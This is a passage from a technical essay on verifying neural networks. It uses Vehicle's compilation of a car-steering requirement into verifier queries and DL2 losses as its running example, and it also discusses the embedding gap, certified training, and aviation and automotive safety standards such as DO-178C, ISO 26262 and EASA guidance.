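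False counterexamples are less dangerous than false UNSAT results. DNNV catches them by running the network on the reported input and checking whether the property fails there. A false UNSAT has no such quick test, because it concerns infinitely many inputs. One of the few practical checks is to send the same specification to a second verifier, which is the best argument for a language with many back ends.

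CAISAR's language, WhyML, can express properties that its verifiers struggle to check. It can state that two networks never differ by more than a set amount, but every verifier the team tried on such a property ran out of time. CAISAR's generality also makes it slower. To check the robustness of one older type of classifier, CAISAR with PyRAT needed about 20 seconds per case, while a tool built only for that task needed roughly 0.05 seconds.

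### Why leave training alone

VNN-LIB, DNNV and CAISAR all start from a finished network. Their developers don't argue at length against a compiled loss, but there is a good argument for their design. A verifier checks the final weights, however they were produced. If every query about the car's controller returns UNSAT, it doesn't matter whether an engineer trained the controller on examples, copied it from another project or typed in the weights by hand. The vancomycin network, for example, passed the verifier without a compiled loss.

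On this argument, the loss is not part of the evidence for safety, because if a bad loss produces a network that violates the requirement, the verifier will reject it. The origin of the loss then matters only for how well training works, and engineers should be free to use any method that works better.

One candidate is certified training, which builds a simple verifier into the loss. Suppose $v_\theta(x)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ violates the requirement at the input $x$, and $R$ is the region that the requirement covers. A loss like Vehicle's uses gradient search to look for bad inputs in $R$, so it can miss the worst one. Certified training calculates an upper limit $\bar v_\theta(R)$ instead, for example by pushing the whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer. The true worst case lies between the two:

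$$\max_{x\ \text{found by search}} v_\theta(x)\ \le\ \max_{x \in R} v_\theta(x)\ \le\ \bar v_\theta(R).$$

If training reduces the right-hand side to zero, that result is itself a proof that the requirement holds throughout $R$ (apart from rounding).

The upper limit can be far too pessimistic, however. If the car's controller has learned $y = -1.8x + 0.9p$, the forecast is $0.2x - 0.1p$, which never exceeds 0.975 in size, well within the allowed 1.25. A simple interval calculation gives a range of ±8.775 for $y$ and ±9.75 for $2x - p$, then adds them to get ±18.525. It treats the two parts as independent, although they depend on the same readings and almost cancel. Dividing the square of readings into 4,225 smaller squares, each 10 centimetres wide, lowers the upper limit to 1.245, just below the allowed 1.25. Although this division is easy with two inputs, it is infeasible with 792. Better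 methods of calculating the upper limit exist, but they take more computation at every training step.

Separating training from verification also has a drawback. If the loss encodes a slightly different property from the query, as in the earlier robustness example, slow verification runs can fail repeatedly. Certified training doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still has to write the requirement into the training code. The argument for separation is also compatible with using Vehicle only for its queries, as the vancomycin team did.

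### When a model is tested against itself

Safety engineers care more about the query than the loss because people will rely on the query's result. Their concern predates neural network verification. In *Methodological Issues in Model-Based Testing*, Pretschner and Philipps (2005) discuss ordinary software whose developers write a model of the intended behaviour and use a tool to derive tests from it, each with an input and an expected output. Some developers were also generating the program from a model, so they considered whether one model could be used for both the tests and the program.

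They concluded that generating a program and its tests from the same model gives up most of the value of the tests. A test compares what a program does with what it should do, which is informative only if the two descriptions are partly redundant. With a common model, "the code (or model) would be tested against itself". Suppose a model of a car's steering contains a sign error, so that the car steers left when it should steer right. The generated program steers left, the generated test checks that it steers left, and the test passes. Someone therefore has to compare the results with the original requirements by hand.

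Such tests can still reveal a fault in the code generator or a false assumption about the program's surroundings, such as the hardware, operating system or older software. For this reason, Pretschner and Philipps reject skipping tests altogether once the model is right.

Pretschner and Philipps compare this arrangement with three others. A test model extracted from finished code also lacks redundancy. A hand-made model used only for testing restores it, as long as the people who build the model don't work too closely with those who specify the program. They give the example of car manufacturers, who want to check suppliers' parts against their own specifications. They think two separate models, one for development and one for testing, are the best option but cost the most. They add that nobody had yet confirmed the expected benefits empirically.

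Pretschner and Philipps don't discuss neural networks, so any conclusion about specification compilers is an inference, but part of their argument applies directly. If the specification gives the road width as 8 metres instead of 6, the loss trains the controller to use the extra width, and the verifier query still passes.

The comparison is also weaker because gradient descent doesn't guarantee that a network meets its specification. A correct code generator produces a program that behaves exactly as the model prescribes, so checking one against the other reveals little. But verifying a network trained on a compiled loss shows whether it violates the specification, though not whether the specification is right.

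The specification also has the advantage of being abstract. Pretschner and Philipps want a test model to be simpler than the program, because otherwise people could just as well examine the program. A model that generates code must include every detail the program needs, but the car's specification only limits the correction and leaves the exact value to the training examples. A reviewer therefore checks two limits instead of a network's weights, which recovers some of the benefit that a shared model normally loses.

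### What standards for ordinary software require

Standards for safety-critical software set specific requirements for independence. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, compared with 5 of 62 at Level C. Independence here means that someone other than the developer verifies the work, although a tool may take that person's place. The definition does not require the check and the product to come from separate documents.

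DO-178C also requires two-way trace links between the system's requirements and high-level software requirements, between those and low-level requirements, which a programmer can turn into code without further information, and between low-level requirements and the source code. Two-way links must also connect requirements to tests and their results.

DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, comes closer to Pretschner and Philipps's point. The requirements that a model is built from must exist outside the model, so that engineers can verify the model against them. The same model can't serve as both the high-level requirements and the design used to produce the code.

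DO-330 covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool can be trusted for a particular job. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C treats a tool more strictly if its output becomes part of the product, because such a tool can insert an error, while a verification tool can only fail to detect one. For Level A software, a tool whose output flies on the aircraft needs TQL-1, the most demanding of five qualification levels. A verification tool needs only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers also use its results to justify dropping other checks.

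ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, grades tools by whether a malfunction could introduce or miss an error and by how likely someone is to notice the malfunction. A tool that could do such harm unnoticed needs TCL3, the highest of three confidence levels. Each safety requirement must link to its source, its implementation and its verification. The main safety reviews may need a reviewer from a different team or even a different organisation, depending on the risk.

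None of these standards was written for specification compilers, so applying them takes interpretation. Under DO-178C, the part of Vehicle that produces queries resembles a verification tool, so TQL-5 or TQL-4 seems appropriate. The part that produces the loss is harder to classify. The loss shapes weights that become part of the product, which suggests the stricter category, but engineers could avoid qualifying this part by verifying the weights afterwards, normally with the query. However, if the same compiler generates both the loss and the query, a fault in a shared part, such as its handling of the rescaling, could corrupt both. The query would then be a weak reason for leaving the rest of the compiler unqualified.

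ISO 26262 leads to a similar result through different reasoning. A compiler fault that made the query contradictory would make the verifier return UNSAT for every network. If nothing else in the project would expose the fault, the compiler belongs at TCL3. A separate check that was likely to expose it would lower the required confidence level. If a Vehicle specification counts as a model under DO-331, the plain requirement that the car stay on a 6-metre road must be stated in another document.

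### Tracing a requirement to a trained network

These rules assume that people write the low-level design, but in machine learning the training process produces it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the aviation standard that the two bodies are drafting together, describes such a design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

Their draft deals with this by ending the trace instead at a machine learning constituent, a unit made up of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Ordinary system development assigns requirements to the unit, and the draft then sets objectives for the data, the training and the verification. For the car, the unit would contain the network and the code that rescales its readings. A solution property $\Phi$ describes almost exactly this combination, so a Vehicle specification would fit the boundary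 well, although that match is an inference.

The first issue of the new standard covers only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and only functions up to the equivalent of Level C. This excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. At Level C, DO-178C requires independence for only a few objectives, but the new standard has its own list of objectives, so one can't infer its requirements from DO-178C.

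The standard is late. Its first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its own approach learning assurance. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report EASA wrote with Daedalean, a company working on machine learning for aircraft, describes a W-shaped development process. The traditional V-shaped process runs down from requirements to implementation and back up through verification. The W adds a peak in the middle, where engineers verify the training before they implement the model. A later step, titled "Independent data and learning verification", applies independence to the data and the training, not to the notation of the requirement.

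The agency has set out what developers must achieve but not how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, which the German Aerospace Center published in 2026, notes that no regulatory guidelines name the tools or methods to use. The paper also lists maintaining traceability from a system's operating conditions down to its neural networks as a key remaining challenge. A specification compiler could supply some of the links needed, since one file would connect a requirement to a loss, a query and a verdict, but it is unsettled whether an authority would accept those links.

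Binding rules are still some way off. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and published them on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. In June the agency released a new version of its concept paper, which developers use as guidance in the meantime, and extended it to reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

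Road vehicles already have such a document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a lower status than a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262 with safety requirements for AI components and a life cycle for their datasets. Like the aviation drafts, it addresses the trained model through its requirements, data and evidence instead of its individual weights.

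### Reviewing the specification and qualifying the compiler

Pretschner and Philipps themselves write that a common source would be acceptable if the model is valid and the code generator works correctly, since only the assumptions about the environment would still need testing. Supporters of specification compilers can try to meet both conditions.

To meet the first, someone other than the author can review the specification against the plain requirement. This fits DO-178C's definition of independence, which concerns who does the checking. For the car, the review is fairly easy because the limits are in metres, and the Agda proof would expose a forecast limit that was too loose. But the proof can't show that the real road is narrower than the specification assumes, and a reviewer who shares the author's wrong belief about the road won't notice either.

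The second condition is more technical. The existing machine-checked proofs of Vehicle's translations help, but they are not enough for qualification, which concerns the actual program engineers install, including its version, its documented requirements and the tests that show it works in their setting.

A project could also regain some redundancy without duplicating everything. A second engineer, who has seen only the plain-language requirement, could write the car's query by hand in a few lines of VNN-LIB and run it on a different verifier. This would apply Pretschner and Philipps's two separate models only to the check, and training could still use the compiled loss. The extra work is small for two inputs and a forecast, but it grows quickly for specifications of several hundred lines, where a reviewer is also more likely to overlook a mistake.

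## Does the query say what the requirement says?

An engineer who writes the car's query by hand has to convert metres into the two rescaled numbers that the network receives. If the engineer makes a mistake, UNSAT is still a valid proof, but of the wrong property. Vehicle's compiler does this conversion automatically, and its translation of the car's requirement is exactly right. Other requirements are harder to translate, and even the car's query rests on an assumption about the deployed software.

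### Too strict or too lenient

As before, $\Phi$ is the requirement on the network together with its embedding function $e$ and unembedding function $u$, and $\Xi$ is the property of the bare network that the verifier checks. They match exactly if, for every network $g$,

$$\Xi(g) \Leftrightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e).$$

A safety proof needs only the left-to-right implication. If that fails, $\Xi$ is too lenient, and a network can pass the verifier and still steer the car off the road. If only the right-to-left implication fails, $\Xi$ is too strict. Any proof is still valid, but the verifier may report counterexamples that could never occur, and the engineer may waste days retraining the network.

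It is hard to tell which of these applies by reading $\Xi$, because its numbers no longer refer to metres or roads. The car is the easy case because its embedding function only shifts and scales, which removes only the units. Other embedding functions turn a switch into a number or a sentence into several hundred numbers, and most vectors of that length correspond to nothing in the problem space. The term "embedding gap" covers all these cases, but a compiler can handle some better than others.

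### Deriving the car's two queries

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers*, set out how the compiler works. It first replaces the names in the specification with their definitions, until only numbers, comparisons, logical connectives and calls to the network are left. If $r_0$ is the current reading and $r_1$ the previous one, the car's specification becomes

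$$\forall r_0, r_1:\ |r_0| \le 3.25 \wedge |r_1| \le 3.25 \ \Rightarrow\ -1.25 < f\!\left(\tfrac{r_0+4}{8}, \tfrac{r_1+4}{8}\right) + 2r_0 - r_1 < 1.25.$$

A verifier searches for examples that satisfy a formula, so the compiler negates the requirement. The verifier then searches for two readings within range whose forecast is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25.

Next, the compiler takes the network call out of the formula. It puts a new variable $y_0$ in place of the network's output, introduces $x_0$ and $x_1$ for the inputs, and adds two equations:

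$$x_0 = \frac{r_0 + 4}{8}, \qquad x_1 = \frac{r_1 + 4}{8}.$$

The readings must now disappear, because a Marabou query can refer only to the network's inputs and outputs. The compiler uses Gaussian elimination, which means solving an equation for one variable and substituting the result everywhere else. Here it gives $r_0 = 8x_0 - 4$ and $r_1 = 8x_1 - 4$. The lower limit on a reading, $8x_0 - 4 \ge -3.25$, becomes $x_0 \ge 0.09375$, and the upper limit becomes $x_0 \le 0.90625$. The forecast becomes

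$$y_0 + 2(8x_0 - 4) - (8x_1 - 4) = 16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 - 4.$$

A forecast of at most −1.25 therefore means that $16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0$ is at most 2.75, and a forecast of at least 1.25 means that it is at least 5.25. The compiler writes the second condition with every sign reversed. These are the two queries that Daggitt and colleagues print in the Vehicle paper, with the ranges shortened here:

```
query 1                          query 2
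0.09375 <= x0 <= 0.90625         0.09375 <= x0 <= 0.90625
0.09375 <= x1 <= 0.90625         0.09375 <= x1 <= 0.90625
16 x0 - 8 x1 + y0 <= 2.75        -16 x0 + 8 x1 - y0 <= -5.25
```

A solution to query 1 is a case where the car is about to leave the road on the negative side, and a solution to query 2 is one where it is about to leave on the positive side. Every step can be reversed, so a network satisfies the specification exactly when neither query has a solution.

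The compiler also has to record what the verifier's answers mean. Vehicle's manual gives the example of a network whose output must be at least 0.5 everywhere and at least 0.75 somewhere. The first half holds if the answer is UNSAT, and the second holds if it is SAT. The compiler therefore builds a tree with "and" and "or" at the branches and queries at the leaves, and marks which queries it negated. After the verifier has run, Vehicle combines the answers up the tree to determine whether the original property holds.

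The same equations convert a counterexample back to the original units. For the faulty controller described earlier, $8x - 4$ converts the network input 0.625 to 1 metre.

Vehicle's tutorial shows this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark. One property says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". "Straight ahead" includes a distance between 1,500 and 1,800, which becomes a network input between about −0.3035 and −0.2986. One of the networks fails, and Vehicle reports the counterexample in the original units, with a distance of 1,799.99 and a heading of 3.099997 radians. But the property applies only to headings of at least 3.10, so strictly this point does not refute it, likely because of rounding. The network probably fails just inside the region, but an engineer should rerun it there before retraining.

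### Several quantities behind one input

In the car's specification, each reading feeds one network input, so the compiler can solve an equation for each reading. If several unknown quantities share an input, there are too few equations, so the compiler uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which works with inequalities.

Suppose the engineer prefers to write about the car's true position $c$, which lies within ±3, and the sensor error $\varepsilon$, which lies within ±0.25. The reading is $c + \varepsilon$, so the rescaling gives $c = 8x_0 - 4 - \varepsilon$. Substituting this into the limits on $c$ leaves four limits on $\varepsilon$:

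$$\varepsilon \ge -0.25, \qquad \varepsilon \ge 8x_0 - 7, \qquad \varepsilon \le 0.25, \qquad \varepsilon \le 8x_0 - 1.$$

A suitable $\varepsilon$ exists exactly when every lower limit is at most every upper limit. Two of the four pairs always satisfy this. The other two give $x_0 \ge 0.09375$ and $x_0 \le 0.90625$, the same range as before. The compiler has derived the maximum reading of 3.25 from the half-width of 3 metres and the error of 0.25.

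The engineer could go further. In the model of the car, the next position is $y + 2c - d + w$, where $d$ is the previous position and $w$ is the change in wind speed. The specification could simply say that for all positions on the road, all permitted sensor errors and all permitted changes in the wind,

$$-3 < y + 2c - d + w < 3.$$

This formula is linear and contains only "for all", so it is within the compiler's published limits. Elimination then gives the familiar bound of 1.25 on the forecast wherever both readings are at least half a metre inside the ±3.25 range. Closer to the edge, the result is less strict than the rule that Daggitt and colleagues derived by hand. If both readings are 3.25, both errors must be exactly 0.25, because otherwise the car would already be off the road. The hand-derived rule then requires $y$ to be between −4.5 and −2, while the compiled rule allows values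 between −5 and −1.

This version is safer to write because its only numbers are the road's half-width, the sensor's accuracy and the wind limit, and a reviewer can check each against a measurement. But it adds constraints to each query, and the engineer still has to get the model of the car right, since the compiler has no independent source for $y + 2c - d + w$.

### What compilation costs

Fourier–Motzkin elimination can produce many constraints because it pairs every lower bound on a variable with every upper bound. Ten of each produce 100 constraints, and eliminating the next variable may multiply that number again. The compiler therefore uses an equation to eliminate a variable whenever it finds one.

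An "or" can also increase the number of queries, because each alternative usually needs its own, as the two sides of the road do. Ten independent two-way choices therefore give 1,024 queries. Vehicle's manual warns that `if`, an `and` under a `forall`, and an `or` under an `exists` are all likely to increase the number. The `and` under a `forall` does so because negation turns "and" into "or". The ACAS Xu property needs only one query, because a violation means that "clear of conflict" has a lower score than all four other options, which joins the four comparisons with "and". The opposite requirement, that "clear of conflict" always has the lowest score, would need four queries, one for each of the other options.

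For images, the main problem is the number of inputs. A robustness specification adds an unknown perturbation $a$ to a fixed image $c$ and passes the sum to the network. Treating each pixel separately produces one equation per pixel, and each equation requires its own substitution through the whole formula. In the 2024 paper, Daggitt and colleagues keep the image whole and solve $a + c = X$ once, splitting the image into pixels only if another part of the specification refers to individual pixels.

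The ACAS Xu specification calls the network separately for each score it compares, so a naive translation would give the verifier several copies of the same network. The compiler looks for duplicate calls after it has solved the equations, because $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are also the same call if another constraint requires $x = y$, and comparing only the text of the calls would miss this.

Daggitt and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* and added timings. The compiler produced 42 queries for ACAS Xu in 0.470 seconds, and compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs in tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs. Verification can take hours or days, so compilation time hardly matters for specifications like these. It is still exponential in the worst case, which a specification with many nested alternatives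 could reach.

### Requirements that the compiler rejects

Elimination works because every step is linear, meaning it only adds quantities and multiplies them by constants. One example in the 2024 paper feeds the nonlinear input $a \times a \times a$ to a network, so the compiler would have to solve $X_1 = a^3$ for $a$ and put a cube root into the query, which verifiers don't accept.

The restriction also applies to the embedding function. Dividing by a fixed range is linear, but taking a logarithm or dividing an image by its own average brightness is not. The ACAS Xu networks receive the distance and angle to the other aircraft. If a requirement referred to the coordinates of the two aircraft, the embedding function would need a square root and an arctangent. The specification therefore has to start from distance and angle, and another program has to compute them correctly.

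Sometimes a small change is enough to make an expression linear. The product of the car's time step and its speed is not linear if both are quantified variables. Making the time step a parameter, whose value the engineer supplies to the compiler, turns it into a constant and makes the product linear, but the proof then covers only that time step.

Quantifiers of different kinds must not be nested. An engineer might want to check that the controller uses its full range of steering, meaning that for every correction between −1 and 1, some readings produce it. Finding a counterexample requires searching for a correction and proving that no readings produce it, but a verifier does one search per query. Vehicle's older manual banned any mixture of `forall` and `exists` over infinite domains within one property, while the current one allows them side by side, as in the example with outputs of 0.5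 and 0.75.

Alternating quantifiers can be hard to spot because "not for all" means "there exists". The current manual shows a property that uses only `forall` but still alternates quantifiers, because a `not` comes between the two `forall`s. In a 300-line specification, the `not` and the second `forall` may be in different functions.

*Compiling higher-order specifications to SMT solvers* (Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues, 2023) reuses the type-checker to explain such rejections. An SMT solver is a general program for solving logical and numerical constraints, and Marabou is a specialised relative. The type-checker's rules for this analysis in effect label each number as constant, linear or neither. A constant times a linear quantity is linear, but multiplying two linear quantities breaks the rules. Because the type-checker builds a proof while checking, the compiler can show which multiplication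 caused the error and which variables it involves.

The check can reject requirements that the solver could handle, since Daggitt and colleagues describe it as under-approximating what the solver supports. For example, $x \times x - x \times x$ is always zero, but a rule that looks at one multiplication at a time would probably still reject it. A needless error message is better than silently dropping the awkward part of a requirement, because the error message makes an engineer do some rewriting, while the omission could produce a query that is too lenient.

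### An exact translation of a wrong specification

A specification can satisfy all these rules and still not mean what its author intended. One example in the 2024 paper is meant to require a network's output to be non-negative for each of ten inputs. It joins the ten conditions with "and", but starts the chain with "false" instead of "true", so the property is false for every network. This does no harm in the paper, where the example illustrates something else, but in a real project every network would fail and someone would investigate. The opposite mistake, starting a chain of "or" with "true", is more dangerous because every network would pass.

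Automatic negation removes the contradictory hand-written queries described earlier, but an engineer can still write a contradictory premise. If the engineer swapped the limits on the readings, the specification would cover only readings that are both above 3.25 and below −3.25. No such readings exist, so both queries would return UNSAT for any controller.

An easy test for mistakes of this kind is to verify a network that should fail. A controller that always outputs zero never steers, so both of the car's queries should have solutions. If either returns UNSAT, the specification is wrong.

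That test does not catch a mistake in the units, and neither does Vehicle's type system, which gives metres and feet the same type, `Real`. The comments in Vehicle's tutorial give the ACAS Xu distances in metres and the speeds in metres per second. The CAISAR team quotes distances for the same benchmark in feet, and at the tutorial's 980 metres per second an aircraft would be flying at nearly three times the speed of sound. The numbers are almost certainly right and the comments wrong. The compiler ignores comments, so the query is unaffected, but a reviewer from aviation would rely on them. Expert review is the main advantage of writing in the problem space, and it depends partly on text that no tool checks.

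### Half a trailer

The car's readings are continuous, so every rescaled number within range corresponds to a possible reading. Yes/no inputs are different. Suppose the controller has a third input $t$, which is 1 if the car is towing a trailer and 0 if it isn't. Consider the controller

$$y = p - 2x + 4\min(t,\ 1 - t),$$

which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. With or without a trailer, the last term is zero and so is the forecast. If the query allows any $t$ between 0 and 1, as is usual, the verifier can choose $t = 0.5$. The forecast is then 2, and a perfectly good controller fails because of half a trailer.

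For a "for all" requirement, this relaxation makes the query too strict but never too lenient, because a proof for every $t$ from 0 to 1 also covers the two values that can occur. For a "there exists" requirement, it makes the query too lenient but never too strict, because the verifier could return an example that cannot occur, such as half a trailer ($t = 0.5$).

The exact alternative is to check both cases separately. The compiler in Daggitt and colleagues' 2024 paper expands a quantifier over a yes/no value into its two cases, so an engineer can write the exact requirement without listing them. But each extra switch doubles the number of cases. With ten switches and two queries for each combination, the car would need 2,048 queries, which would take about 85 days if each took an hour.

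An engineer can combine the two methods by running the relaxed query first. If it returns UNSAT, no further query is needed. If it returns a counterexample with a fractional switch, the engineer splits that switch into two cases and leaves the others relaxed. In the example above, one split is enough to decide the query.

Categories with more than two values also require a choice of encoding. If dry, wet and icy roads are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the relaxed query includes every value in between, and the order of the codes matters because any range that contains both dry and icy also contains wet. Three separate yes/no inputs avoid this ordering, but the relaxed query then includes a road that is dry, wet and icy at once. A linear constraint that the three inputs add up to 1 excludes that case but still permits a mixture of all three.

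### Images and sentences

For image networks, the real difficulty may have little to do with the compiler. The embedding function usually just divides each pixel's brightness by 255. But a requirement such as recognising pedestrians is hard to specify, because nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures of pedestrians.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe this in terms of the data manifold, the set of inputs that a network will receive in operation. A specification should cover those inputs and no others, because there is no reason to demand particular behaviour elsewhere. In most cases the manifold has no precise mathematical definition, so specifications usually require robustness in a small region around each training image instead.

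For images, a query over these regions can be both too strict and too lenient. The regions contain pictures with a faint, finely tuned noise pattern that no camera would produce, and a network that fails only on those may be harmless. They also leave out pictures that matter. If a pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along a sharp outline change from dark to light, which is far more than the region allows. A verified network therefore satisfies a clear property, but how that property relates to pedestrians is a matter of judgement.

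The pixels are also discrete, like the trailer. If each pixel's brightness may change by up to 0.1, it can take as many as 51 values, and a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. There are too many combinations to check one by one, so only the relaxed query is practical.

With text, the compiler cannot handle even the embedding function. This function is another network, trained to assign each word or sentence a vector, often of several hundred numbers, so that similar texts tend to have nearby vectors. It is not linear, and a compiler that eliminates real-valued unknowns cannot solve for a sentence. The specification has to be written in terms of the vectors, so it is no longer in the problem space.

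In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the mismatch between a region of vectors and the meaning of the sentences it is meant to represent the "embedding gap". Suppose the car also takes spoken commands, each represented by a vector of two numbers. "Stop the car" is at (0.2, 0.7) and "halt the car" is at (0.3, 0.5). The smallest box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.5 to 0.7. A verifier can prove that the network brakes everywhere in that box. If "don't stop the car" is at (0.25, 0.6), which is possible because it shares most of its words with the first command, the proof guarantees that the car will brake for that too. "Pull over" may lie outside the box, in which case the proof doesn't cover it.

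A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because no equations turn it back into a sentence the way they turned 0.625 back into 1 metre. Almost none of the points in the box are the vector of a sentence, so the verifier's ability to cover an infinite region is of little use here. The engineer could restrict the query to a list of actual sentences, but then it would be quicker to run the network on each of them.

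Verification is still useful for text and images, because resistance to small changes is worth having. But Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle's main promise, that requirements can be written in terms an expert can check, does not extend to text or images.

### When the deployed code rescales differently

Even for the car, the specification contains its own copy of the embedding function. The line that defines `rescale` describes what the deployed program should do to a reading, and neither the compiler nor the verifier examines that program.

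Suppose an engineer assumes a wider sensor range and writes $(x + 5)/10$ in the car's software, while the specification still has $(x + 4)/8$. The current reading is 1 metre and the previous one was 0.5. The network receives 0.6 and 0.55 instead of 0.625 and 0.5625. For those inputs, the verified property says that

$$2.75 < y + 16(0.6) - 8(0.55) < 5.25,$$

so $y$ can be anything between −2.45 and 0.05. An output of 0 is therefore allowed. But the true forecast is $0 + 2(1) - 0.5 = 1.5$, which breaks the limit of 1.25 and can put the car a quarter of a metre off the road.

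In the specification's units, the wrong code shrinks every reading to 80% of its true value, because $8(x + 5)/10 - 4 = 0.8x$. The network therefore responds correctly for a car closer to the centre than the real one. Even the ideal controller, which would make the forecast exactly zero if the readings were correct, fails. Its output becomes $0.8p - 1.6x$, which leaves a forecast of $0.4x - 0.2p$. If the reading goes from −3.25 to 3.25, the forecast is 1.95.

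The mistake is hard to notice. Readings within ±3.25 now produce network inputs between 0.175 and 0.825, well inside the verified range, so a check for unusual inputs would not flag them. Both queries still return UNSAT. The Agda proof still holds because it concerns the network combined with the embedding function in the specification. Vehicle stores hashes of the specification, networks and datasets, and its `validate` command fails if any of them has changed, but it does not hash the program that rescales the readings.

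A simple test would find this error. The specification maps −4 to 0 and 4 to 1, while the wrong code maps them to 0.1 and 0.9. Testing two points per input is enough if the deployed code only shifts and scales. If it also smooths the signal or replaces missing readings, a few matching values are much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

It would be better to have only one copy. The first layer of the car's network computes weighted sums, and these can absorb the rescaling. If a neuron has weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ and adds a constant $b$, then

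$$w_0\,\frac{x+4}{8} + w_1\,\frac{p+4}{8} + b = \frac{w_0}{8}\,x + \frac{w_1}{8}\,p + \left(b + \frac{w_0 + w_1}{2}\right).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary neuron that accepts metres. After training, the engineer can change the first layer in this way, delete `rescale` from the specification, and verify and deploy the altered network. Unlike the operations that CAISAR adds to the front of a network, this change doesn't make the network larger. It works only if the embedding function is linear and the network begins with weighted sums. The software must still supply metres, not feet.

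The output can also differ from what the specification assumes. The car's unembedding function leaves $y$ unchanged, which assumes that the steering can carry out any correction. When the readings go from −3.25 to 3.25, the requirement calls for a correction between −11 and −8.5. If the steering can manage only −5, the forecast is 4.75 however well the network is trained. An engineer can write this limit into the specification with an `if`, and the verifier will then find a counterexample for every controller. That result would show that the requirement needs revising, perhaps to rule out jumps of 6.5 metres between successive readings.

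## Does the loss say what the query says?

Each step from the car's specification to its two queries is reversible. The translation to a loss discards information by replacing a true-or-false condition with a number and a whole region of readings with a few points. Vehicle's developers nevertheless report a proof that the loss and the queries are equivalent, though some of them have since argued that the usual kind of equivalence has little value.

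### Separating the region from the condition

The compiler could score the car's whole formula, including the premise that both readings lie within ±3.25, by treating "if A then B" as "not A, or B". This works badly in DL2, the logic that Fischer and colleagues designed for training, because DL2 turns "or" into multiplication. It would multiply the penalty for a bad forecast by the distance from each reading to each end of its range. A forecast one metre over the limit would receive a penalty of about 112 if both readings were 0 and about 0.004 if both were 3.24, although the requirement is equally strict at both points.

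Daggitt and colleagues avoid this by using the premise only to set the sampling region. Some premises can't be separated like this. If a requirement applied only when the controller steers left, nobody could list the relevant readings before running the network, so the compiler would have to score the premise too.

The premise is easy to get wrong. An early draft of the Vehicle paper prints a loss function for the car that multiplies the penalty for leaving the negative side of the road by how far the readings exceed ±3.25. That factor is zero for readings in range, so a controller that steers the car off that side incurs no penalty. The correct factor would be zero only outside the range. Daggitt and colleagues note that users are not meant to look inside this function. Someone may also have edited the listing for print, so it is weak evidence about the compiler, but it does show that a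 loss is hard to check by eye.

### DL2's arithmetic

DL2 has only a few rules, which *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) lists alongside those of other differentiable logics. A true statement scores 0, and a false one scores higher the further it is from being true.

| Specification | DL2 loss |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(a - b,\ 0)$ |
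| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

The sum of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero, and their product is zero only if at least one is, so addition matches "and" and multiplication matches "or" when zero means true. There is no rule for "not", so someone has to push each negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, then reverse that comparison.

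Let $F = y + 2x - p_{\text{prev}}$ be the car's forecast, where $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous reading (the letter $p$ alone has another use below). Apart from a detail about strict inequalities, the loss at one pair of readings is

$$L = \max(-1.25 - F,\ 0) + \max(F - 1.25,\ 0).$$

Suppose the readings are 0.5 and then 1, and the controller outputs 0.2. The forecast is $0.2 + 2 - 0.5 = 1.7$, so the loss is 0.45. The network receives the rescaled readings 0.625 and 0.5625, and the left-hand side of the second query, with its signs turned round, is

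$$16(0.625) - 8(0.5625) + 0.2 = 5.7.$$

The query is satisfied by values of at least 5.25, so this point is a solution, with the same excess of 0.45. The sizes need not match in general, because the compiler could divide the whole inequality by 8 without changing its solutions, which would reduce the excess to about 0.056. The important property is that a positive loss at a point in the region always means that one of the queries has a solution there.

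The converse fails when the forecast is exactly 1.25. The requirement is that $F$ be strictly less than 1.25, so this forecast violates it and is a solution to the second query, but $L$ is zero. DL2 treats "less than" as "at most, and not equal", and adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are equal. The penalty makes the score correct but has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The example logic in *Differentiable Logics*, a page of the Vehicle manual, treats strict and non-strict inequalities alike.

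A single value of $F$ may seem too small a gap to matter, but training can lead straight to it. Suppose the training data include a driver's correction of −0.5 after readings of 0 and then 1, which gives a forecast of 1.5. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus the logical loss, with equal weight:

$$(y + 0.5)^2 + \max(y + 0.75,\ 0).$$

The minimum is at $y = -0.75$, where the forecast is exactly 1.25. The example and the penalty pull the output in opposite directions, and the penalty vanishes at the limit. A verifier then finds a counterexample although the logical loss is zero. An engineer could train with a tighter limit of 1.2 and keep 1.25 for the query, but then the loss and the query would express different properties.

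### From "for all" to a few points

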